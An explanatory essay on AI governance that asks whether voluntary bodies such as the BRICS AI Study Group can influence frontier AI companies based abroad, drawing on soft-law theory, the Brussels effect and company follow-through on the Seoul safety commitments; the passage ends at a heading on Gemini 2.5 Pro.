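# Can voluntary multilateral study groups influence frontier AI companies headquartered outside their member states?

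## What is a multilateral AI study group, and what can it formally do?

A multilateral AI study group is a body that governments join voluntarily to share information and propose AI policies. It cannot bind its members or any company. Governments have created several such groups since about 2020. One is the BRICS AI Study Group, in which the governments of BRICS, a diplomatic grouping of large emerging economies, look for common approaches to governing AI.

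Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which developers build into many products. Most of these companies are headquartered in the United States and several are in China, so if a group lacks either country, several leading developers are beyond its members' direct reach.

BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024, and Indonesia in 2025. Lists differ on whether Saudi Arabia counts as a full member. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai counts eleven members, with about 3.8 billion people and nearly a third of world output.

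### The BRICS AI Study Group

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the group at the BRICS summit in Johannesburg on 23 August 2023. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, covered the news in two sentences in *Xi says BRICS countries agree to take quick action on AI research*. Moyo (2023) gives a fuller account in *BRICS bloc commits to secure, equitable artificial intelligence* and quotes Xi on the group's tasks. Members were to step up information exchange and technological cooperation, "jointly fend off risks", and develop AI governance frameworks and standards "with broad-based consensus".

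Xi placed the group inside the BRICS Institute of Future Networks (BIFN). *Brics nations support open, safe and interoperable ICT ecosystem* (Aulakh, 2026) describes BIFN as a platform for joint research on communications technology, chiefly 5G and 6G mobile networks, satellite networks and AI. The AI group therefore sits in the telecommunications branch of BRICS, under communications ministers. This placement suits technical exchange but is a less obvious fit for copyright, competition or data protection, which other ministries usually handle.

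The institute was slow to form, and its starting date is unclear. Moyo dates it to 2016. In *BRICS advances debate on fair access to information technologies in outer space*, an article on the Brazilian presidency's website, Souto traces the BRICS mechanism for future networks to a 2019 Brazilian proposal. Brazil named a national research centre to take part, other members asked for more time to choose an agency, and BRICS completed the arrangement only in 2025.

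The AI group has moved at a similar pace. Thirteen months after Xi's speech, the *Declaration of the 10th BRICS Communications Ministers Meeting* (BRICS, 2024) listed it as one of four study groups under the BIFN Council, alongside groups on next-generation communications, the industrial internet and electromagnetic radiation. Members were still discussing draft terms of reference, and the ministers urged the groups "to start work immediately". At their next meeting, in June 2025, the ministers welcomed the adoption of the terms and the nomination of chairs and vice-chairs (BRICS, 2025). The group therefore had no agreed terms of reference for most of its first two years.

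The AI study group appears to be meeting. Outlook Business' *AI digital ecosystem integration discussed at BRICS working group meeting in Pune* (2026) reports that the BIFN Council reviewed updates from all four study groups in August 2026. The communications ministers met later that week, and India's minister named AI and future networks among the priorities for cooperation, but Outlook Business' *Innovation must remain sustainable people centric Scindia at BRICS Communication Ministers Meet* (2026) mentions no product from the AI group. The following month, BRICS leaders were still encouraging members to nominate national branches for BIFN, as their ministers had two years before.

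As of December 2026, there is no sign that the study group has published a report, draft standard or recommendation under its name. Its members may well circulate papers among themselves, and its updates to the Council were presumably written, but companies cannot respond to documents they have not seen.

Others have been more visible. BIFN's China branch ran a workshop at a United Nations AI summit in 2025, where it presented work on drones and a smartphone motion-capture system, and a Chinese firm showed a pet robot (AI for Good, *Global AI convergence in action*). The branch was promoting applied research, and the workshop had little to do with rules for frontier models. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a book on the subject, comes from academics at Fudan.

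### What BRICS leaders have agreed about AI

The main BRICS text on AI is a statement on the global governance of AI, which the heads of government issued in July 2025. Its guidelines cover only civilian uses.

Much of it concerns the rights of states. The leaders support every country's right to set its own rules within its jurisdiction and to build up its own research, infrastructure and digital economy. They want the United Nations at the centre of any global arrangement and promise to help put two UN bodies into operation, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. They also warn that a proliferation of initiatives could worsen existing inequalities between countries, which is slightly inconsistent with their grouping having its own AI study group.

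The leaders want developing countries to have agreed, safe and secure access to good-quality data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. They want copyrighted work protected against unauthorised use by AI developers, with room for "fair remuneration mechanisms", and they mention transparency about model inputs and outputs. They also want public authorities, standards organisations and UN agencies to help draft technical standards, and they object to standards that shut out smaller firms and poorer countries.

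Some of these points, most clearly paying rights holders for training data, would cost frontier AI companies significant sums if a government enforced them. However, the statement creates no obligation to pay. The leaders write that the guidelines "should be applied through either domestic or applicable international frameworks", and through standards that work across borders. They write that copyright protection "must be in place", but don't specify who pays whom, at what rate or by when.

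The word "companies" appears only twice in the text, once in a passage on the rights and obligations of "States, companies, and users" under domestic law, and once where the leaders worry about barriers to smaller companies. Elsewhere, the leaders say governments intend to cooperate with the private sector. They name no firm and set no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. They come closest to addressing frontier developers when they warn that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could deepen inequality "if concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

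In the New Delhi Declaration of September 2026, quoted in Mint (2026), the leaders committed themselves "to implement" the 2025 statement. They also recognised the importance of respecting intellectual property in AI training and paying rights holders fairly, and called for a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". According to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), they also want their intellectual property offices to cooperate more closely on AI.

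States promised to implement the 2025 guidelines, which take effect through domestic law, international frameworks or standards. Implementing them therefore requires Brazil, India or another member to act under its own powers. If no member acts, Google and OpenAI have nothing new to comply with.

At the same summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, made a proposal that would have affected the companies more directly. ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach* reports that he recommended BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, backed by mandatory reporting of serious incidents. The AI passages that Mint quotes from the declaration include neither measure, so for now this is only one member's proposal.

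### Formal powers

All of these texts are soft law, meaning written norms, such as codes, guidelines and declarations, that no court enforces directly. Soft law can still matter because a legislature can copy it into a statute or a purchasing office can write it into a contract, and the statute or contract then has legal force.

A proposal from the BRICS AI Study Group goes through many stages before it can become an obligation. If the group's experts agreed that developers should publish test results in the main languages of member countries, they could put this to the BIFN Council. It would then presumably go to the BRICS working group on communications technology, then to the ministers and perhaps to the leaders, with consensus required at each stage. The result would be a sentence in a declaration. Developers would have no duty to publish anything until a member government passed a law,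 issued a regulation or adopted a standard, and members are free to do none of these.

The group can take more modest steps without anyone's further consent. It can collect information, compare national rules, draft model texts and help members arrive at UN meetings with a shared position. The 2025 statement includes a promise to coordinate in other international forums, and such coordination may be the group's most practical use.

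In their 2024 article *BRICS Wants to Shape Global AI Governance, Too*, Mahrenbach and Papa took the phrase about frameworks and standards in Xi's announcement to imply a push for binding standards, in line with China's own preference for binding rules. This was a reasonable guess at the time, but the leaders' statement of the following year consists of guidelines, and the New Delhi commitment leaves the means to each member. If China did push for binding standards through BRICS, the published texts do not show that it succeeded.

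Bodies of this type commonly lack legal power. Countries that produce or trade copper, nickel, lead and zinc have long run study groups that have no power over mining firms, and the better-known AI bodies do not have much more power.

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 as a forum for governments and experts. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The partnership includes Brazil and India but not China or Russia. The Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies agreed on principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process in 2023. Some developers now publish reports on how they follow the code. The UN scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in 2025, consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity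 and assess evidence on AI without prescribing policy.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Power over members | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS AI Study Group | BRICS governments | Exchange information; develop frameworks and standards by consensus | None | None |
| Global Partnership on AI (OECD) | More than 40 governments, including the US, India and Brazil | Share research and policy advice; promote the OECD's AI principles | None; the principles are voluntary | None |
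| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven governments and the EU | Set principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | None; political commitments only | None; companies choose whether to follow the code and report |
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | Assess evidence on AI for all UN members | None | None |

The entries in the two right-hand columns are nearly identical across these bodies. Any difference in their influence on companies must therefore come from who belongs, whom the text addresses, and what the members are willing to do on their own.

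### Which companies are outside?

A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and every other government is an outside government. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the United States, so every BRICS member is an outside government for them. They do a good deal of business in BRICS countries, notably India and Brazil. However, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China or Russia, so a threat to restrict sales there would mean little to either company.

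The position is reversed for Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose home government belongs to BRICS but not to the G7. The G7 can publish a code for advanced AI developers, but it does so without these companies' home government as a member.

The labels apply to individual governments rather than blocs. India and China are both BRICS members, but India is as much an outside government for Alibaba as it is for Google, and Indian officials cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou any more than one in California. The obvious way for other BRICS members to influence a Chinese developer would be through the Chinese government, which might disagree with them about what needs to change.

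### Why BRICS members disagree

A group that works by consensus can propose only what all its members will accept. Mahrenbach and Papa gave several reasons to expect agreement to be difficult. Members regulate AI very differently at home. India and China distrust each other, and India blocked many Chinese apps on security grounds in 2020. Enlargement roughly doubled the number of governments that must agree.

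BRICS has a mixed record on joint technology projects. Mahrenbach and Papa pointed to progress on sharing satellite data, but also to a planned undersea cable that had not materialised. More than two years later, in the New Delhi Declaration, the leaders were still asking a committee to propose next steps for a feasibility study of such a cable.

Members also depend on Western technology to very different degrees, which may be the harder problem because it affects what each of them could lose. China has its own frontier developers and cloud companies, and is exposed mainly to American controls on advanced chips. Russia is under Western sanctions and has less access left to protect. The UAE has tied itself more closely to American suppliers. G42, its leading AI company, accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. India's large software industry uses American models and cloud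 services every day. Ethiopia has little computing capacity of its own and would struggle to replace a foreign supplier that left.

BRICS Policy Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats digital infrastructure (computing power, storage, networks and cloud services) as a shared concern and a key area for cooperation. All the members want more of it, but Russia risks little by supporting a demand that annoys American companies, while India or the UAE could lose a lot. A consensus text will therefore tend towards what the most exposed members can accept. This would help explain why the 2025 statement firmly asserts the right to regulate but is vague about what should be regulated.

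At the New Delhi summit, China's President Xi proposed a BRICS AI Open-Source Zone that would include training for engineers and cooperation on large language models. In the opinion article *Can BRICS make AI public resource for Global South?*, Nawab argues that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could reduce dependence on a few proprietary platforms. Nawab adds that users would still need computing resources, good data and technical skill.

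The argument has some force, because a university that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not need the developer's continued permission. But many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China would be promoting its own companies' products through BRICS. India has shown it is wary of Chinese software. Members can all endorse a "self-reliant digital ecosystem" while meaning different things by it.

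### Five levels of influence

A study group's "influence" on a company can range from a photograph at a summit to a redesigned model. A five-step scale distinguishes these cases. The examples below use an invented company, Halden AI, based in Seattle, and an invented study group whose members include Brazil, India and South Africa.

1. **The company signs or attends.** Halden sends its head of policy to the group's annual meeting and signs a pledge on child safety. Its products stay as they were.
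2. **The company discloses information.** Halden gives the group its assistant's error rates in Hindi, Portuguese and Zulu, which it had previously kept private.
3. **The company changes a product in member markets.** Halden starts to label AI-generated video for users in Brazil, India and South Africa. Users in Canada see no label.
4. **The company changes the product worldwide.** Halden puts the same label on AI-generated video in every country where it operates.
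5. **The company changes how it trains, tests or releases models.** Halden holds back its next model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it can help with cyberattacks, using a method that the group recommended.

The levels are ordered by how far a change reaches into a company, from public relations to the development of the model itself. A higher level does not always mean a greater burden, since a frank disclosure at level 2 could embarrass Halden more than a small label at level 4. A company could also skip levels, for example by changing a product without signing anything.

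Timing alone is weak evidence for any of the five. Halden might have labelled its videos because European law required it or because a competitor had already done so, and the study group's recommendation might have come out in the same month by coincidence. Crediting the group requires some reason to think that Halden would have acted differently, or later, without the recommendation.

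## How could a group with no legal power change a company's behaviour?

A study group cannot order a company to do anything, so it must work through people who affect the company's costs or sales, such as regulators, customers or auditors. It could do this in at least five ways: producing expert findings that governments accept, comparing companies in public, enlisting other organisations, writing texts that members later enact, and getting its members to make the same demand at the same time.

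Each of these requires several steps to succeed, and every added step makes success less likely. If there are four steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding, all four will succeed about one time in four. So it matters which step is most likely to fail.

### Expert findings

Governments often don't know what they want on a technical subject until specialists explain it to them. Haas (1992) called a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a practical purpose.

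When officials cannot estimate the consequences of a problem, they ask specialists. The specialists explain what causes what, and the officials use that explanation to work out their country's interests. If specialists in several countries give the same explanation, their governments tend to move towards the same policy, which they can then impose on companies. Haas expected this influence to last longer where the specialists become established in ministries and international secretariats.

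A study group's experts might find that the assistant made by Halden AI, the invented Seattle company, gives dangerous medical advice far more often in Zulu than in English. Health ministries in three countries could then accept the finding and tell Halden to fix the problem.

The step from finding to policy is the weak one. Haas drew on a study of economic planning after the Second World War in which experts could agree only on matters well away from political conflict, and AI is not such a matter. He also accepted that the distribution of power between states still limits what experts achieve. The BRICS group may not contain an epistemic community, since governments choose who attends, and officials from Moscow, Brasília and New Delhi may share few beliefs about what makes AI dangerous.

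In a well-known case, scientific findings about the ozone layer apparently changed a company's behaviour. In March 1988, after nearly two decades of equivocation, according to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), the American chemical company DuPont called for a complete phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and foams. It made about a quarter of the world's supply. Three weeks earlier, its chairman had said that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Between the two statements, an international scientific team reported that ozone levels had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over some densely populated areas of the United States and Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

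Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argued that DuPont acted out of commercial interest. The main CFCs had earned it little since the late 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were freely available. An international limit would create a market for them. DuPont also expected strict American regulation if the industry did nothing. It publicly endorsed international limits in September 1986, before the 1988 report.

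Maxwell and Briscoe accepted that the science mattered, since it had alarmed the public and revived the threat of regulation. But the company it influenced also expected to have a more profitable product, and its home government was ready to act. A BRICS panel that reported on Halden could not count on either of these conditions.

### Public comparison

A group can also test several companies' products in the same way and publish the results itself, without going through ministries. Customers, investors or journalists notice, and a company with poor results improves its product because it has lost business or fears that it will.

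Customers put pressure on CFC producers in the 1970s, though no study group was involved. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of consumer products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosol cans. Other companies followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk before any federal ban. European producers had access to the same evidence but faced different customers and rules, and they went on selling CFCs for aerosols because their governments rejected the American approach.

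The effect of embarrassment without lost sales is harder to assess. DuPont had pledged in 1974 to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, and three senators wrote to remind it of the pledge shortly before the 1988 decision. DuPont said that the letter made no difference. Its officials then visited several senators to explain the new policy, but not the one who had instigated the letter. The letter had evidently embarrassed the company, but this doesn't show that it changed what the company did.

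The comparison is therefore most likely to fail because the people who read it buy nothing from the company. Halden will care about its error rate in Zulu if a South African bank is ready to switch supplier over it. A group could improve its chances by comparing countries as well as companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford said in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), that some firms follow strict rules everywhere because they can't risk letting other customers see that Europeans get better protection. A table of what Halden offers users in Berlin but withholds from users in São Paulo would exploit this worry.

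A group that works by consensus may struggle to publish such a table, because China would have to approve a ranking in which Chinese developers might come last.

### Orchestration

In orchestration, an international body steers companies through intermediaries such as auditors, standards bodies or campaign groups. International organisations use it widely, according to *Orchestration* (2015), a book chapter that sets out the idea. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) contrasts it with delegation. A government that delegates work to a contractor can dismiss the contractor, but an orchestrator has no such control over an intermediary. It has to find one with similar goals, offer it money, guidance or public endorsement, and hope that its work affects the company.

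Acting informally can get round governments that would block a formal decision. Some member states of the World Health Organization wanted to remain the only official source of news about disease outbreaks in their territory. The organisation built networks that spread outbreak information over the internet. The networks had proved useful against SARS by the time governments became aware of them, and the governments ratified them.

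For AI, the obvious intermediaries are testing laboratories and auditors. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argued that because nobody can fully explain how large models produce their outputs, authority passes to whoever certifies and audits those models. Tran saw this as an opening for technologically capable middle powers, and used India, Singapore and South Korea as cases. The argument concerns influence over institutions and bargaining between states. It leaves open whether an American company would change a model because an Indian auditor found fault with it.

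Abbott and colleagues expected that when orchestration fails, the main reason would be that the intermediary is willing but not capable. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation worked with multi-ethnic campaign groups that shared the goal. The groups achieved little because both sides of the conflict despised them for refusing to take sides. A university laboratory in Johannesburg might be just as willing to test Halden's models but lack the computing power, staff or access. If it certified the models anyway, it would create the appearance of governance without the substance, which Abbott and colleagues call "whitewashing".

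They add that even weak orchestration may be worth having, since it should usually be compared with no governance at all. This is too generous where buyers rely on the certificate, because a hospital that trusts a worthless test may be worse off than one that knows the product is untested.

Some BRICS members may also object to an auditor independent enough to be credible abroad. Several are authoritarian, and Abbott and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to be reluctant to give up control to outsiders.

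### Soft law that members later enact

After ministers or leaders endorse the experts' draft rule, a member state's legislature can copy it into law. A regulator then enforces the law, and the company complies.

Legislatures do copy from abroad. According to Bradford, governments borrow European rules partly because the rules are precise and available in several languages, and because copying them saves an overstretched civil service the work of drafting. A study group's text could save the same work if it read like a statute, but the BRICS leaders' 2025 passage on copyright is not written that way.

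Even a well-drafted text can stall in the legislature. Natorski (2025) found in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that companies and campaigners take part in AI diplomacy, but states still set the agenda, settle the text and decide whether to implement it.

### Can one market's rules spread worldwide?

If Brazil enacts the rule, it will apply to what Halden sells there, and Halden could leave its products unchanged everywhere else. Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect explains when a company would go further. The effect occurs when companies adopt one large market's rules worldwide because a single global product is cheaper than several versions. Bradford named it after the EU's rules, which have shaped products from chemicals to privacy settings.

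According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a company facing a strict rule first decides whether to stay in the market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) lists five conditions for the rule to spread: a large market, regulatory capacity, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that the company cannot sensibly split by country.

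**Market size.** A company adjusts when access to a market is worth more than the cost of adjusting. This depends on how many customers the market has, how rich they are and where else the company could sell. An EU directive on recyclable parts and heavy metals barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with large European sales adjusted. A study group has no market of its own. Each member controls access only to its own market, so a ban by one leaves the others open. Countries where a company sells nothing, such as China in OpenAI's case, cannot influence it through market access.

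**Regulatory capacity** means having institutions that can write and enforce rules, including the power to shut a company out of a market. The group has no such capacity, and its members have it to varying degrees. In 2014 Bradford thought that few governments outside the United States and the EU had enough for their rules to have global reach. A study group could help a little by letting several small regulators share one testing method and the people trained to use it.

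**A preference for strict rules.** The strictest rule tends to spread because a product that satisfies it can usually be sold under laxer rules too. But groups that need consensus tend to agree on weaker rules or none. Even the EU has no common corporate tax rate to export, because its members disagree about having one.

One condition is that the rules target something that cannot move away. Companies can move capital to escape a rule, but their consumers stay where they are, so members of a study group do well on this condition if they regulate what companies sell to their residents. They would do badly if they regulated where Halden trains its models, because Halden can train them elsewhere and probably already does.

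A company applies a rule worldwide when making separate versions of its product for different countries is illegal, technically difficult or too expensive. This depends on the product and the rule, and some AI rules are much easier to confine to one country than others.

As a body, a typical study group therefore fails the tests of market size, capacity and strictness. Whether it passes the other two depends on what its members choose to regulate.

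Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that Bradford treats compliance as approval of European values. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and was fined €1.2 billion there in 2023, and they argue that it complies because refusing would cost more. Bradford's 2014 article takes a similar view, describing companies that would prefer another rule and adjust only because they can't afford to lose the market. A company that risks nothing by ignoring a study group's text will therefore probably ignore it, even if the text is well written.

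### Do the great powers decide?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner would expect even less of such a group. In a 2007 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he argued that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He defined great powers as governments that regulate very large markets, which at the time meant the United States and the EU. They agree, and everyone else follows, when both gain from a common rule and their industries can adapt to it cheaply. When adapting is expensive, each keeps its own rules, as happened with genetically modified crops, and the rest of the world split between the two.

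Drezner argues that weaker states can obstruct powerful ones, but that the powerful states then move to another forum. Medicine patents are the hardest case for this argument. In 2001 campaigners appeared to have won an international declaration that gave governments more freedom to put public health ahead of patents. The United States then signed bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent terms, which Drezner took as evidence that the victory had been short-lived.

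Replying in the same Cato Unbound exchange, Florini wrote that Drezner makes a useful point about states but "badly overstates his case". Bradford disagreed with Drezner more specifically, arguing that the great powers need not agree if the five conditions hold, because companies adopt the stricter rule for their own convenience.

This dispute is about whether the EU needs the consent of the United States. Neither position gives a study group much reason to expect influence, because it has no unified market and, in the case of BRICS, does not include the United States. China would surely count as a great power today, so Drezner's argument suggests that BRICS could at best produce a rival standard.

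However, Drezner was explaining global rules. If Halden labels AI-generated video only for users in Brazil and India, that change is at level 3 on the five-level scale of influence, a change in member markets, and no great power had to agree to it. Drezner's argument applies mainly to level 4, a change to the product worldwide, and level 5, a change in how the company trains, tests or releases models.

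### A common demand

Governments with modest markets can try to combine their bargaining power. The study group chooses one demand, each member adopts it under its own law, and each threatens to exclude companies that refuse. A company then has to weigh the risk of losing all these markets at once.

Bradford's rule about market access can be turned into simple arithmetic by allowing for the chance that a government is bluffing. A company complies if:

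*cost of the change < probability of exclusion × profit at stake*

All the figures that follow are invented. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa want Halden to have an outside laboratory test every new model before release. The testing would cost Halden $300 million, however many countries ask for it. Halden would lose $200 million of profit in each country that excluded it, and it puts the probability of exclusion at 0.5.

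| Who makes the demand | Cost of complying | Expected loss from refusing | Halden's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | $300m | 0.5 × $200m = $100m | Refuses |
| Four countries, same demand | $300m | 0.5 × $800m = $400m | Complies |
| The same four, after two drop out | $300m | 0.5 × $400m = $200m | Refuses |
| Four countries, four different demands | $300m for each demand | $100m for each demand | Refuses all four |

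If the four countries each make a different demand, Halden has no reason to meet any of them, even though the same four markets are at stake. Meeting all four demands would cost Halden $1.2 billion, compared with an expected loss of $400 million from refusing them all. Meeting one demand would satisfy only one country.

Separate demands can add up, according to Bradford, when several governments are strict about different things and a company can't make a different version of its product for each market. The company may then end up following a combination of rules stricter than any one government required. But this works only if each government's market is worth complying for on its own, which is not true of any of the four here.

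The result depends heavily on the cost being fixed. If Halden could run the tests for one country at a time, at $75 million per country, a single country's threat would be enough, since $75 million is less than $100 million. Coordination helps most with expensive changes that a company has to make only once, such as changes to how it tests a model.

Research on economic sanctions offers some indirect support. Bapat and Morgan, in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, found that sanctions by several countries work more often than sanctions by one, which earlier studies had not found. The difference depended on how many issues were at stake and whether an international institution was involved. Sanctions target governments, so the parallel with companies is loose, but the finding suggests that members should keep their list of demands short and coordinate through a central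 body.

Holding the members together is the hardest part. If Halden tests every model before release, Indonesia gets the safer product whether or not it joined the threat, so it has a good reason to let the others take the risk. Halden can also persuade members to drop out. If two do, its expected loss falls to $200 million, $100 million less than the cost of complying. It could therefore offer each of them up to $50 million in discounts or local investment and still do no worse than by complying.

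### Would the members carry out the threat?

The probability of 0.5 depends on whether Halden's executives believe a government would really exclude the company. The threat is credible only if the government would gain more from carrying it out than it would lose from giving up the service and from any retaliation, for example by Halden's home government.

Excluding Halden gains a government less than it first appears to, because Halden has already refused by then and the government won't get the tests it asked for. Exclusion does protect residents from an untested product and leave room for other suppliers, and companies will take the government's next threat more seriously.

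Suppose South Africa values all this at $150 million. Losing the service would cost it $100 million, and it expects $80 million of retaliation. That $180 million total exceeds the gain, so its threat is not credible. If Halden knows this, it faces only three credible threats, with an expected loss of exactly $300 million. Halden then no longer gains anything by complying, although all four governments still officially support the demand.

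South Africa would have a stronger position with a better outside option, meaning what a government or a company can do if they reach no agreement. If South African users could switch to another model at a loss of only $50 million, the total cost would fall to $130 million and the threat would be credible again. Companies have outside options too, and a developer with fast-growing sales elsewhere can afford to lose a market.

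The study group mostly helps by shaping what governments demand. It can combine four demands into one. Its experts might find a test that reveals most of the same dangers for $150 million instead of $300 million, in which case credible threats from two countries would be enough. A shared method would also help a small regulator prove that Halden had not complied. But the group can't close a market or bear the consequences of closing one. The threat has to come from governments willing to lose the service, and a consensus text with eleven signatures doesn't show how many governments are willing.

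## Have frontier AI companies kept promises made to foreign governments?

Frontier AI companies have partly kept their promises to foreign governments. The leading developers have mostly published the documents they promised. They have been less reliable in keeping promises that could delay or block a model, and four of them have since weakened their pledges to pause development. Breaking these promises carries no penalty, so the companies that kept them did so for other reasons.

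### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korea obtained the best-known promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from sixteen companies at a summit they co-hosted in May 2024. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Nine of the signers were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The others included Mistral AI from France, two organisations from the UAE, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. Naver and Samsung are South Korean, but both hosts were foreign governments to the other fourteen signers.

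Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and handling severe risks from its models. It had to set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would treat as intolerable, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. Companies could revise their approach later if they publicly explained why.

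Under the promise that the UK and South Korea secured, companies may withhold sensitive details from the public but should still share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". The most useful information about American models might therefore go only to the US government, while other governments, such as Brazil's, would get the public version.

The Seoul commitments were also only partly new. Their opening paragraph repeats, almost item by item, what American and other companies had promised the White House in 2023, including outside testing, protection against theft and labels for AI-generated content. Nine of the sixteen Seoul signers had already made those promises. The main addition was the framework, with its thresholds and deadline.

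### Who published a framework?

Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. The table shows what they had published by December 2025. It draws on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and on an earlier version of that list from soon after the deadline.

| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework, before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
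| A framework, after Seoul and by early 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft at first) |
| A framework, later in 2025 | Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The Seoul commitments cannot account for all twelve frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that companies began publishing them in September 2023, before the summit. Anthropic's came first. OpenAI has written that it published its framework "following" the UK's first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but this does not show that the summit prompted it. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, when it presumably knew what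 commitments it would sign there.

The case for influence rests on Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI, which had no frameworks before and all published them in early February 2025, just before the deadline or as the summit opened. No law required them to, and it's hard to see why six such different companies would otherwise have published within the same two weeks. The Seoul commitments therefore probably led to several frameworks that would have appeared later or not at all. Publishing a framework counts as disclosure, level 2 on the five-level scale. A framework reaches level 5 only if a company trains, tests or releases a model differently because of it.

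The governments made little use of their own deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU had set a goal at Seoul of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit. The summit's final statement contained none. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on company frameworks in hotels around Paris. Any criticism of companies that missed the deadline came from campaigners. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracks AI companies' promises, judged that most of the sixteen original signers had failed to meet every part of the commitment.

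Mistral missed the deadline even though its home government hosted the summit where the promise was due. Governments evidently don't always press their own companies to keep promises made abroad, particularly when the company is a national favourite.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised far more without devising new practices.

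These scores don't measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. The benchmark is stricter than the Seoul text and comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

Some of the findings bear directly on what the companies signed. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The companies had also agreed to give public reasons for changing their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and it was often unclear who had the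 final say.

Pausing would have been the hardest part of the promise to keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This comes close to abandoning the central Seoul promise, since the 2024 text has no exception for a company whose rivals do not pause.

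Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Its letter grades, the best of which was Anthropic's C+, therefore come from fairly demanding judges. The weakened pledges are easier to check because earlier and later versions of the frameworks are public.

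The retreat is unsurprising given the analysis of threats in the previous section. A developer that paused could lose its lead and a great deal of revenue. Neither the UK nor South Korea had threatened to do anything if a company carried on, so a company could expect to lose almost nothing by breaking the promise, apart from some embarrassment.

Two of the missing frameworks were still unpublished in mid-2026. Future of Life Institute reviewers wrote that Z.ai had published none and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This is a reasonable complaint about the grading, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it agreed to publish.

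Other companies have kept revising their frameworks. The institute's reviewers link the fuller versions of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. So from about mid-2025, it is difficult to separate the effects of the Seoul commitments from those of legislation.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

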